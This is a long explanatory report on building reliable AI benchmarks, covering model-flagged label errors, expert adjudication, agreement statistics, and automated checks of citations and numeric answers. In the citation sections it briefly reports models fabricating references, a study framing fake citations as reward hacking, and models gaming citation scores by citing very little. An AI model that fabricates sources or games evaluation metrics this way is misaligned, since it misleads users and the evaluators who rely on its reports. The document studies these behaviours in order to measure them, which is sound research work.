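Few teams can afford to have several experts recheck every item. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used models to choose which labels the experts should see. In its benchmark, lexEN, the task is to choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a given sentence. The benchmark builds on 4,917 items that an earlier team had already corrected. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items (about 7%) where at least six disputed the label went to human review.

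Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a meaning for each item. They did not see the existing label or which meaning any model had chosen. The screen did highlight meanings that earlier annotators or models had identified as plausible, which may have influenced them. Under a rule fixed in advance, two matching votes set the label. The team removed an item if at least two experts could not answer it or all three chose different meanings. The review changed 211 labels, left 96 the same and removed 56 items. One of the replaced labels had defined "the past week" as seven days starting on a Sunday.

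The team found 211 wrong labels by reviewing only 363 items, but we can infer little from this about the 4,554 items that no lexicographer reviewed. Philippov and colleagues also warn that the method may favour language models. A label could change only if the panel disputed it, so every correction moved towards an answer that at least one model had selected.

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review by Gema and colleagues had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, and the other 29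 were new. However, that review had corrected 85 keys among the questions tested, so checking only the questions where all 12 models agreed on a different answer would have missed 51 of those errors, or 60%.

In some of these misses, one or two models dissented, and a lower threshold would catch them. A lower threshold does not help when the models share the key's mistake. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* asked five models 59 questions for which the published text gives one answer and the official correction gives another. When a model gave one of those two answers, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. All five models gave the erroneous answer on three questions. If a builder had copied the keys for those three questions from the uncorrected text, the panel would have agreed with the keys and no expert would have reviewed them.

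Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this with three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when their answers were shuffled between questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a harder one. These rates are too high if some of the published keys are wrong. When a unanimous panel disagrees with the key, the key is probably wrong if the subject is easy, but in a hard subject the panel's agreement is much weaker evidence and experts have to decide.

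Giving models better evidence helps more than asking them to think again. When *Unanimously Wrong* gave models documents that contradicted their shared answer, they abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of 746 answers. A panel checking life cycle labels should therefore be given the cited source and any later corrections.

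Auditors also need to treat all models alike. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, first checked by hand the answers marked wrong for only some of its models, and found valid solutions missing from the key. Adding only those solutions would have been unfair to the other models, but the 18,866 different answers marked wrong were too many to check in full. As a compromise, it reviewed every one that had come up at least six times in any of the experiments, then rescored all the systems.

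Experts can look for errors a panel missed by checking a random sample of the items it didn't flag. If they check n items and find no wrong keys, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among unflagged items is about 3/n, which is 1% for a sample of 300 and 10% for a sample of 30.

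## What happens when experts disagree or no single answer exists?

When two experts give different answers to the same item, one of them may have made a mistake. They may also have read the prompt differently, used different methods that their profession accepts, or taken different positions on a question that research hasn't settled. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a builder has to find out why the experts disagreed before deciding what to do with the item.

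Estimates of bioenergy emissions illustrate all four causes. The range that Donaldson and colleagues cite, from −56 to 163 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, comes from McManus, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Challenge clusters facing LCA in environmental decision-making*. It covers only lignocellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from woody or grassy plant material, and its two ends are averages, so single results may fall outside it. A figure below zero means that growing the crop removes more greenhouse gas than the rest of the fuel's life cycle emits. The estimates depend on the plant, its yield, how farmers grow it and what each study assumes about carbon in the soil. An answer key that accepted the whole range would be useless, because it would pass both a model that called the fuel a net store of carbon and one that called it far worse than petrol, which emits roughly 90 grams per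 megajoule.

### Four causes of disagreement

If one expert has made a mistake, the builder corrects the label. For example, some early studies put corn ethanol's emissions at nearly 120 grams per megajoule, about 30% above petrol's. McManus and colleagues point out that these studies assigned none of the refinery's emissions to its co-products and used outdated data for key industrial processes. An expert who had taken the figure from one of these studies would probably withdraw it once a colleague explained these problems.

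If the prompt is ambiguous, the builder rewrites it. "How do the emissions of corn ethanol compare with those of petrol?" could refer to the fuel's own life cycle (an attributional assessment) or to everything that changes when demand for the fuel rises (a consequential assessment). *Environmental sustainability of biofuels*, a 2020 review, describes a study in which US corn ethanol emitted 20% less than petrol on the first reading and 47% more on the second, because higher grain prices changed how farmers used land. Missing context can also lead experts to different answers. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labelled X-rays without the patient's history, and some chose a broad finding where others chose a specific one.

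Experts who agree on the question can also calculate different numbers, because they can choose between accepted methods. One assessment of UK wheat ethanol put its emissions at 51 grams per megajoule when it divided them between the fuel and its co-products by energy content, and at 64 when it divided them by economic value. The figure was 68 by substitution, which subtracts the emissions of the goods that the co-products replace. Regulators' methods also differed in 2015. The EU's renewable energy rules used energy content for most biofuels, while the UK's rules for transport fuel had economic value as a fallback.

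If the builder names the method in the prompt, the item has one right answer but no longer tests whether a model can choose a method. Alternatively, the builder can accept several answers, each pairing a number with its method. Accepting anything between 51 and 68 would wrongly pass an answer of 58, which none of the three methods produced, and an answer of 51 from a model that claimed to have used substitution. The prompt also has to supply the underlying data, because these figures come from one assessment. Even naming "substitution" may not be specific enough. For electricity from rapeseed, substitution gave a saving of 60% if the co-product replaced peas and 21% if it replaced soy.

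Some questions remain open even when everyone knows the methods. If farmers sell corn for fuel, others may clear land elsewhere to grow the missing food, and nobody can observe this effect directly. Model estimates of the resulting emissions for US corn ethanol ranged from 14 to 82 grams per megajoule, depending on assumptions about earlier land use and world markets. *Life cycle assessment (LCA)*, a 2021 review, still listed measuring land use change among the field's critical challenges. If a benchmark item asks for a single figure, the right answer is "not settled", ideally with the assumptions that cause the spread.

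An item whose correct answer is "not settled" needs a similar-looking partner with a firm answer, such as a land use calculation in which the prompt fixes every assumption. Otherwise, a model could get every unsettled item right by answering "not settled" to everything. The "not settled" label also needs evidence, because one expert's uncertainty doesn't show that the field is uncertain. The item's record could cite two credible sources that reach incompatible conclusions and give a date for checking whether later research has settled the question.

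### An adjudication protocol

Donaldson and colleagues note that life cycle assessment has no widely accepted procedure for settling disagreements between experts. Their study had too few double reviews to measure agreement. The steps below combine practices from other fields.

1. Freeze the prompt, the sources and the instructions before anyone starts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage correct work after false accusations, makes this the first step of its protocol.
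2. Have two experts answer independently. They should not see the existing label, each other's answers or any model's answer. Each writes a short reason and quotes the passage that supports it. They can also reply that they cannot answer, and say why. The lexicographers who worked for Philippov and colleagues could specify that no listed meaning applied, that the list itself was inadequate or that the text was defective.
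3. Compare the answers. A match sets the label. Then calculate agreement for each stratum, and if it is below a threshold fixed in advance, revise the instructions and start that stratum again.
4. Let the two experts read each other's reasons and discuss the items on which they differ. They may change their answers, but the originals stay on file.
5. Send what remains to a third expert, who sees both sets of reasons and the original materials. This expert can choose one answer, accept several, label the question "not settled", or send the prompt back for rewriting.
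6. Record the decision, its cause and its date, along with any dissent and the reason for it.
7. Reopen an item only on stated grounds, such as a correction to the source, a change in the relevant standard or a documented argument that the experts had not considered. New experts then review it, and any change waits for the next release. A model's disagreement is a reason to look at the item again, but it should never change the label by itself.

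The experts' written reasons are the most useful evidence of why they disagree. If an expert reads a colleague's reason and withdraws their own answer, the disagreement came from a slip. If each accepts the other's answer as right for a different question, the prompt is ambiguous. If they name two permitted methods, the item needs to specify one method or accept a set of answers. If both cite good evidence and neither changes their mind, the question may be unsettled.

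Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use a similar sequence in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* to build standards for judging AI answers about the news. A senior expert settles single items, and the team revises the standard if disagreement persists. When experts disagree at a deep level, which they call "reasonable pluralism", the team asks a larger group and finally takes a majority vote. The resulting label depends on whom they invited, so "not settled" would often describe such a case better.

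A benchmark can keep some disputed items. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, 57 of 1,500 items got inconsistent labels at different stages of review. A senior researcher removed 21 because their questions didn't test the intended risk. The team kept and flagged the other 36, which were valid but fit more than one category.

### How to measure agreement

A simple percentage can make experts seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two experts each accept or reject 100 answers.

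| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Expert A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. But Expert A accepts 90% of the answers and Expert B accepts 85%, so they would agree on most of them even if both decided at random at those rates. They would both accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and both reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, which makes 78% in total. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

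κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is so low because the experts rarely agreed on which answers to reject. Of the 20 answers that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only five. If both experts had accepted the same 45 answers, rejected another 40, and split on the remaining 15, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70.

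*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the ratings at random. In the example, α = 1 − 0.15 / 0.22 = 0.32, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha can also handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others, so it suits a project in which each expert reviews only some of the items.

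*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports a more extreme case from real data. Medical experts looked for factual errors in sections of chatbot answers, and two experts judged 114 of the sections. They agreed on 81% of these, yet alpha was only 0.05. Both experts found an error in 90 sections, and neither found one in two others. The researchers had mostly chosen sections in which an earlier reader or a model had suspected an error, so the experts nearly always answered "error". Chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

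With an alpha that low, the ratings can't separate good sections from bad ones in this sample, but the experts aren't necessarily careless. With so few sections, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.27. A builder should therefore publish the whole table, or at least report agreement separately for each answer. In the invented example, agreement is 91% on acceptances (2 × 80 out of the 175 the experts gave between them) and 40% on rejections (2 × 5 out of 25).

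By a common convention, an alpha of 0.8 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. The experts who judged the neutrality of AI answers for Goldfarb and colleagues reached 0.72. But a single figure for a whole benchmark can hide large differences between subjects. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, reports an alpha of 0.75 for questions on sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology and 0.20 for immunology, though the last figure comes from only 16 claims. A life cycle benchmark would probably show a similar difference between questions on emission factors and questions on interpretation.

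### Ways to settle a disagreement

Dropping every item on which experts disagree can badly distort a test, though it is the easiest policy. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5 as an error detector using only the 1,339 sections on which all the first readers agreed. Those readers had agreed on an error in just six sections, and only 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. After medical experts ruled on the disputed sections and those that only GPT-5 had flagged, the figure rose to 90%. The second figure may be too high, because GPT-5's own flags helped determine which sections the experts saw. Still, a hospital relying on the first figure would have rejected a detector that was finding real errors.

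A majority vote among three or more experts costs little and needs no meeting, but most of the panel can overlook the same thing. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured this for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists graded photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The consensus found moderate or worse disease in 210 images, and the specialists' earlier majority vote had missed 25 of them (11.9%). This comparison favours discussion by design, since the same three people cast the votes and set the consensus. In a more independent check, the majority vote of a separate group of three ophthalmologists missed 34 of the 210 (16.2%).

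Discussion helps when experts have missed something that a colleague can point to, such as a process left out of an inventory. Of the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, 69 involved overlooked microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 39 involved marks such as dust on the lens. Discussion also exposed an unclear definition. Some specialists had been counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. But a panel takes more expert time than any other method, and a confident senior member can talk the others out of a correct answer.

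Asking a third expert to decide costs much less, because that person sees only the disputed items. But one person's habits then determine the label for every hard item. Among Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators, medical experts disagreed with each other on 19% of the sections and fact-checkers on 33%. Cecil and Freedman also warn that a convincing but wrong comment can sway an adjudicator. Reading both sides' reasons reduces that risk somewhat. So does keeping the original answers, because a later reviewer can see what the adjudicator overruled.

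The last option is statistical pooling. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each expert is and weights the answers accordingly. It usually starts from the majority answers and uses them to estimate how often each expert gives each answer when another one is correct. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the most probable answer to every item, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. For one item, the probability of answer k is proportional to:

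p_k × Π_r e_r(k, a_r)

Here p_k is the share of items for which k is correct, a_r is the answer that expert r gave, and e_r(k, a_r) is the chance that this expert gives that answer when k is correct. Suppose two experts who are right 70% of the time say yes, one who is right 95% of the time says no, and each answer is correct for half of the items. The odds for yes are (0.7 / 0.3)² × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.29, so the method gives "no" a probability of 78% and picks it over the majority's answer.

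In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. But the raters were simulated, and some were designed to be unhelpful. Without the unhelpful raters, the advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points. The method also assumes raters err independently, whereas real experts tend to share training and therefore mistakes.

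It did much worse on real X-rays with only two raters. Fytas and colleagues compared its output with the decisions of a senior radiologist who had resolved disagreements between two others. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, kappa was 0.23. A simple rule that counted the disease as present if either radiologist saw it reached about 0.90, probably because the senior radiologist usually sided with the one who had seen something. Two raters provide too little information because, even for yes-or-no answers, the method has to estimate five quantities (how common "yes" is, and two error rates for each rater) from a table with only three independent numbers.

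Discussion followed by a third expert is therefore the better choice for a few hundred life cycle items with two answers each. Pooling becomes useful when at least three people have each rated many of the same items.

### Does consensus hide legitimate disagreement?

Critics of adjudication argue that disagreement is information, and that publishing only one label discards it. If three experts choose economic allocation and two choose substitution, a model that chooses substitution has given a respectable answer. Giving it the same mark as a model that invented a method would be unfair, and would also lead developers to believe that the profession has a single view. Philippov and colleagues describe a body of research that takes this position and recommends publishing and modelling the variation.

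The usual reply is that a benchmark needs a decision rule. Two laboratories that score the same answer have to get the same result, and without a rule each could choose the expert who favours its product. The choice can greatly change how models rank. Fytas and colleagues ranked models by labels that radiologists had taken from X-rays, and again by labels from the written reports on the same patients. For atelectasis, the two rankings of one family of fine-tuned models had a correlation of only about 0.21.

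The reply is right that a rule is necessary, but the rule doesn't have to produce a single label. It can accept several answers or mark a question "not settled". The criticism applies mainly to builders who force a majority answer onto questions of method or open research. It is much weaker for slips, such as misreading a table, because they aren't points of view worth preserving.

A middle course is to score by the adjudicated label and publish every individual rating next to it, as Philippov and colleagues did. All three lexicographers agreed on only 124 of their 363 reviewed items, and two of the three agreed on another 183, so a user may want to treat the second group with more caution. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset about rumours on social media, also recorded each person's confidence and second-choice answer, so that the ratings could be turned into a single label or a probability for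 each possible answer.

The builder can use the published ratings to calculate a second score that gives partial credit. If five experts split three to two, the majority answer could earn 1 point, the minority answer 0.67 and any other answer nothing. The builder should first remove careless mistakes from the ratings, or models will earn credit for repeating them. A small panel gives only a rough idea of how opinion divides across the profession. If two out of three experts choose an answer, the 95% Wilson interval for its support in the profession runs from 21% to 94%.

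Sometimes a less detailed question removes the disagreement. Philippov and colleagues found that experts agreed more often when closely related dictionary meanings were merged. A life cycle item could similarly ask which stage of production emits the most instead of asking for a total to the nearest gram. A less detailed question is also easier for models, so the change only makes sense if the finer distinction doesn't matter in practice.

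### How many expert hours does double review take?

The estimate below is for a suite of 200 items. It assumes that experts disagree on a quarter of them, a rate between the two that Cecil and Freedman found, and that discussion settles half of those disagreements. The times are also assumptions, and a builder should replace them with timings from a pilot.

| Step | Calculation | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
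| Independent answers | 200 items × 2 experts × 15 minutes | 100 |
| Discussion | 50 items × 2 experts × 10 minutes | 17 |
| Third expert | 25 items × 20 minutes | 8 |
| Total | | 125 |

The independent answers take most of the time, so cutting down on discussion saves little. If the experts disagreed on half the items instead of a quarter, the total would rise only to 150 hours. If each answer took an hour, as a case study might, the total would rise to 425 hours.

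Having two experts review fewer items saves more. Suppose half the items concern scope or interpretation and the other half have labels copied from official tables or calculated by program. Two experts could answer all 100 items in the first half and a random 20 in the second. One person could then spend five minutes on each of the other 80, checking its source or calculation. The first step would take about 67 hours instead of 100. If the experts found wrong labels among the 20 sampled items, the rest of that half would need a full review.

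Recruiting enough experts may be harder than raising the money. Full double review needs 400 independent answers, more than twice the number of usable reviews Donaldson and colleagues got from volunteers. A suite of this size would probably need paid experts.

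## How can a program check citations?

Checking a citation takes six stages. A program can do most of the work, but the later stages need more judgement.

| Stage | What the checker decides | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Which words are the title, authors, year and identifier | Program for labelled fields, model for free text and PDFs |
| Lookup | Whether the identifier or title leads to a record | Program |
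| Matching | Whether title, authors and year agree with that record | Program for most fields, model or person for the rest |
| Status | Whether the source is retracted or out of date | Program with a suitable list |
| Location | Whether the quoted passage appears in the source | Program, if the answer quotes word for word |
| Support | Whether the passage backs the claim | Model, tested against people |

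### From reference to record

Many references that look invented are real ones that the software misread. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, could not trace 939 of 5,514 references in survey papers about AI and attributed 78.5% of these failures to text garbled during extraction from PDFs. Only 48 references had no similar entry in the databases.

A language model extracts references better than fixed rules do. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports tests of the CiteTracer checker, in which rules extracted author names correctly 85.6% of the time, rising to 98.2% after a model reread the text. The full system still called 69 of 1,015 real references (6.8%) fabricated when it worked from PDFs, and 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) when it worked from BibTeX, a format that labels each field. A benchmark can therefore ask for citations in labelled fields and use a model to extract them from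 answers that don't follow the format.

Next, the program follows the identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), or searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. This step is necessary even when the model can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web search still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they gave. The program also has to compare the reference with the record it finds, because a model can attach a real DOI to the wrong paper.

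For most of that comparison, the program standardizes capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations, then uses simple string matching. This settled 94.1% of the fields in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). On a sample of 521 harder fields, a model and a human each chose one of three labels and agreed about 80% of the time.

The builder also has to decide which mismatches make a reference fake. Li and colleagues count a wrong year as a hallucination. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) also allows a wrong year or journal, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. For most items, it's sensible to accept a reference if a reader could find the intended source,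 and to log smaller errors separately. Emission factors are an exception, because each year's edition contains different numbers.

Ready-made tools raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references and missed between 1 and 15 of the 33 problematic ones. RefChecker, built by Russinovich and colleagues, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 real references. If 50 of a model's 1,000 citations were fake, a tool with those error rates would flag about 48 of the fakes and about 480 real citations. Flags should therefore be used only to select references for closer inspection.

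Tests on tidy references can hide how often a checker wrongly rejects genuine citations. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on two sets of real references. The model flagged none of the 3,586 taken from official database entries as fake, but it wrongly rejected 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) collected from manuscripts and other scholarly sources. A builder should test the checker on references as models write them.

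### Retractions and old editions

A program needs a database to check for retractions, because language models usually miss them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 high-profile retracted articles, and in 82% to 88% of cases they answered that the article had not been retracted. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, the OpenAlex database flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. Those retractions were all at least two years old, so OpenAlex may miss a larger share of recent ones.

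Published error rates for detecting superseded editions are hard to find. A builder can keep a table of the editions the benchmark relies on, with the date each replaced the last. The checker should compare the cited edition with the year in the prompt rather than always require the newest one. For example, a question about how the UK electricity factor changed between 2025 and 2026 needs both editions.

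### From passage to support

If a model has to quote its source word for word, a program can search the source for the quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 clinical questions. The program allowed for small formatting differences and for an ellipsis within a quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a model grader found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

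Most of the other quotations supported only part of the claim. When the researchers searched the sections Claude had read for better quotations, the supported share rose to 85.1%. A low support score can therefore mean that the model chose poor quotations from a source that does support the claim.

Judging whether a source supports a claim takes a model or a person, and models tend to be too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources from a report with planted errors. The models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest errors and nearly all the claims with obvious errors, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. These rates come from a single, deliberately misleading report, so they may not hold for ordinary answers.

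Other studies found better but still imperfect agreement between models and people. In *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal questions, two law-trained annotators who collaborated on the project judged that 80% of the claims the model flagged did need attention. The model caught 87.5% of the claims they would have questioned. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreement ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the model and the annotator.

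Suppose a judge rejects 30% of good citations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 80% of a model's citations are good, its measured score will be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%. A builder needs to measure the judge's error rates on a sample that people have checked before publishing the score.

### Four measures

A single citation score can hide which stage went wrong. For example, a hypothetical answer makes six claims and cites one source for each of the first five. One source doesn't exist, one is about another subject, one is on topic but gives a different figure, and two support their claims.

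| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence rate | Real sources / citations given | 4/5 = 80% |
| Relevance | On-topic sources / real sources | 3/4 = 75% |
| Citation precision | Citations that support their claim / citations given | 2/5 = 40% |
| Citation recall | Claims that the citations fully support / claims that need support | 2/6 = 33% |

In 2023, Gao and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations that defines precision and recall more carefully. A statement counts toward recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, fully support it. A citation counts toward precision only if its statement passes that test and the citation isn't superfluous. A citation is superfluous if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations would be enough without it. Two sources that each supply half of the evidence can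 therefore both count, though neither would under the simpler definition in the table.

### Choosing the denominator

Donaldson and colleagues show how easily a definition can go wrong. They print the hallucination score for one answer as:

h = x / N

Here x is the number of correct citations and N is the total number the model gives. A model with only correct citations would get a "hallucination score" of 100%, so the score is a rate of correctness.

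Subtracting the score from 1 doesn't fully fix the formula, because the reviewers sorted citations into four groups. Suppose an answer has ten citations, of which six are correct and relevant, two don't exist, one is irrelevant, and one is real but inaccessible to the reviewer. The printed formula gives 60%, and subtracting that from 1 gives 40%. But only 20% of the citations are invented, or 22% of the nine the reviewer could verify.

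The paper first averages the scores of separate answers, then describes a rate pooled across all verifiable citations. These methods can give very different results. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is invented, and another has nine, one of them invented. Averaging the two answers' rates of invented citations gives (100% + 11%) / 2 = 56%, while pooling the citations gives 2/10 = 20%. Naboulsi uses a third measure, the share of answers with at least one bad citation, which would be 100% here.

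The pooled rate estimates the risk in a randomly chosen citation, and the average of the per-answer rates estimates the rate in a typical answer. Either is legitimate if the builder states which one the benchmark uses. Publishing the counts for each answer lets readers calculate the other, but the builder still has to decide how to treat answers with no citations, since their rate is 0/0.

### What zero errors prove

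When reviewers find no invented citations from a model, as Donaldson and colleagues did for several, the usual way to limit its true rate is the *rule of three*. This is the same 3/n limit that applies to a sample of golden labels with no errors. If a model invents a share p of its citations, the chance of seeing none in n independent citations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

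p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a program finds no errors in 30 citations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 9.5%. Donaldson and colleagues suggest using at least 1/H data points to test a model whose hallucination rate is H, but finding no errors in a sample of 1/H is not enough to rule out that rate. A model that invents 10% of its citations would produce ten citations with no errors 35% of the time.

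The rule assumes that the checker catches every fake. HalluCiteChecker, one of the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, caught 18 of 33 fakes. If a checker with that detection rate finds nothing in 30 citations, the upper bound on the share of fakes is about 18%. Citations from the same answer may also be wrong for the same reason, so 30 citations from three answers are weaker evidence than 30 from separate answers.

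### Hard cases

Some real sources are missing from the databases, so a failed match doesn't prove that a reference is fake. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references and matched 95.1%. Removing non-academic sources and rereading the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and they then searched Google Scholar for the rest. They compared the share still unmatched with its level before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the increase to hallucination.

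A builder can use this idea by running the checker on life cycle studies published before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Almost everything it flags in those studies will be a false alarm or an ordinary human error. People still have to review the suspicious cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 225 references whose details looked inconsistent and 239 with no title match. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no matching publication and some of the details were clearly made up.

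The checker also needs a label between "real" and "fake". Naboulsi labels a court case "unverifiable" if the legal database can't match it, because academic databases don't cover US case law. In that study, database lookup alone agreed with a human's labels on only 46% of a sample, so a model with web search rechecked the doubtful references. CiteTracer has a similar middle category, "potential", for sources such as blog posts. A checker for life cycle assessment needs one too, because practitioners often cite government reports, company documents and database manuals. A list of documents that experts have already confirmed would reduce manual review.

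If a standard is behind a paywall, a program can use the publisher's catalogue to confirm that the standard and its edition exist, but not to check what a clause requires. Someone with a licensed copy can check the clause and record the result. Sometimes reviewers can use an accessible national edition instead, such as India's edition of ISO 14040. A benchmark shouldn't count a citation as invented when its reviewers couldn't open the source.

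If the passage supporting a claim isn't on the cited page, the program can search the rest of the document. If it finds the passage elsewhere, it should record a location error but still give credit for the source, because a wrong page number is a smaller fault than citing a real document that doesn't support the claim.

For example, a model might write that the UK electricity factor fell by 36% and cite the government report that gives 26%. The reference would pass every stage before the last. A program can catch this error by searching the cited row for the claimed number. But finding the number doesn't prove that the source supports the claim, because it may refer to something else.

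A model can also avoid penalties by citing very little. Naboulsi collected 43,200 answers from 12 open-weight models at different stages of training. The models gave 0.46 citations per answer when the prompt allowed them to admit uncertainty, compared with 0.87 under a neutral prompt. The versions that had only learned to predict text, without later training as assistants, had an estimated fabrication rate of 0.77% when asked for citations, but they seldom cited anything. One gave citations in 5.3% of its answers across all the prompts.

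Citation recall exposes this tactic, because an unsupported claim counts against the model whether or not it has a citation. A model could still keep its recall high by making a single safe claim, so each item should list the facts that need a source. The benchmark should report an honest "I can't find a source" separately from a false citation. Rewarding the number of citations would instead encourage models to cite too much. Naboulsi trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, without data on which sources existed. It scored answers from the assistant versions higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

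### Scoring the source, evidence and answer together

*LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in a benchmark about scientific papers. A system receives a question and a list of papers, and must return the relevant papers, the location of the evidence and the answer. For one question, it must find how much two methods improved robots' success rates and how many real-world tasks each improvement covers. The correct figures are 28% over 12 tasks and 42.5% over four. Three models that tried to answer without the papers gave plausible but wrong numbers.

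The benchmark scores the three parts separately. For papers, it calculates precision, recall and their combined F1 score. For evidence, it compares the paper, the type of evidence and the page, plus the table or figure number where there is one. For answers, it uses a measure such as accuracy for multiple choice. *Joint success* requires all three parts to be right, so a correct answer with the wrong page fails. If a system got each part right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, its joint success rate would be about 51%.

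Joint scoring keeps a system from getting credit for a lucky guess, but the answer key has to list every acceptable location. Papers often give their main result in both the abstract and a table, and a system shouldn't fail for citing the one the annotator left out. The separate scores help to diagnose such cases, as do two easier versions of the test, one that supplies the right papers and one that supplies the evidence itself.

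LitTraceQA has 55 public development questions and a larger collection of 4,978, but no baseline results yet. Liu and colleagues list what a final release still needs:

- a uniform format for evidence locations, so that a program can score them
- official splits between public and hidden questions
- a decision on whether to separate or remove questions that need only one paper
- documented licensing for the metadata, paper text and annotations
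- results from baseline systems that can search the papers, using all the proposed scores
- a documented human review, with agreement rates if several annotators take part

They add that if the checks remain mostly automatic, the release should state which properties it can't guarantee. Licensing may be the hardest of these requirements for a life cycle benchmark to meet, because the text of the paid standards and databases a checker relies on can't simply be published with the code.

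## How can a program check units, amounts and balances?

An answer can cite the right source and still get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose an item asks for the emissions from 250 kWh of electricity, at a factor of 0.40 kg of CO2 equivalent (CO2e) per kWh. The correct answer is 250 × 0.40 = 100 kg CO2e. To grade a reply, a program reads the number and unit, converts them to a common unit, checks that the unit is the right type, and compares the value with the golden label. If the reply lists inputs and outputs, the program can also check whether they balance.

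### Reading the number

A grader that misreads numbers can fail almost every correct answer. LegalBench includes tax questions from a dataset called SARA, and its scorer for these deleted decimal points before looking for a whole number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Xiao and Cai (2026) corrected the scorer and regraded stored answers from Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks. The original scorer had accepted 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers. The corrected one accepted 87 to 91, and Luna fell from first place to last.

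The scorer also accepted some wrong answers. It read $2,594.87 as 259,487, so that amount passed although it was 100 times too small. The formula was also faulty when the correct tax was zero. It accepted an amount p for a reference r if |p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1, so when r was zero, only amounts between 0.09 and 0.11 could pass. Because the scorer could read only whole numbers, no answer could pass on the four cases with a reference of zero.

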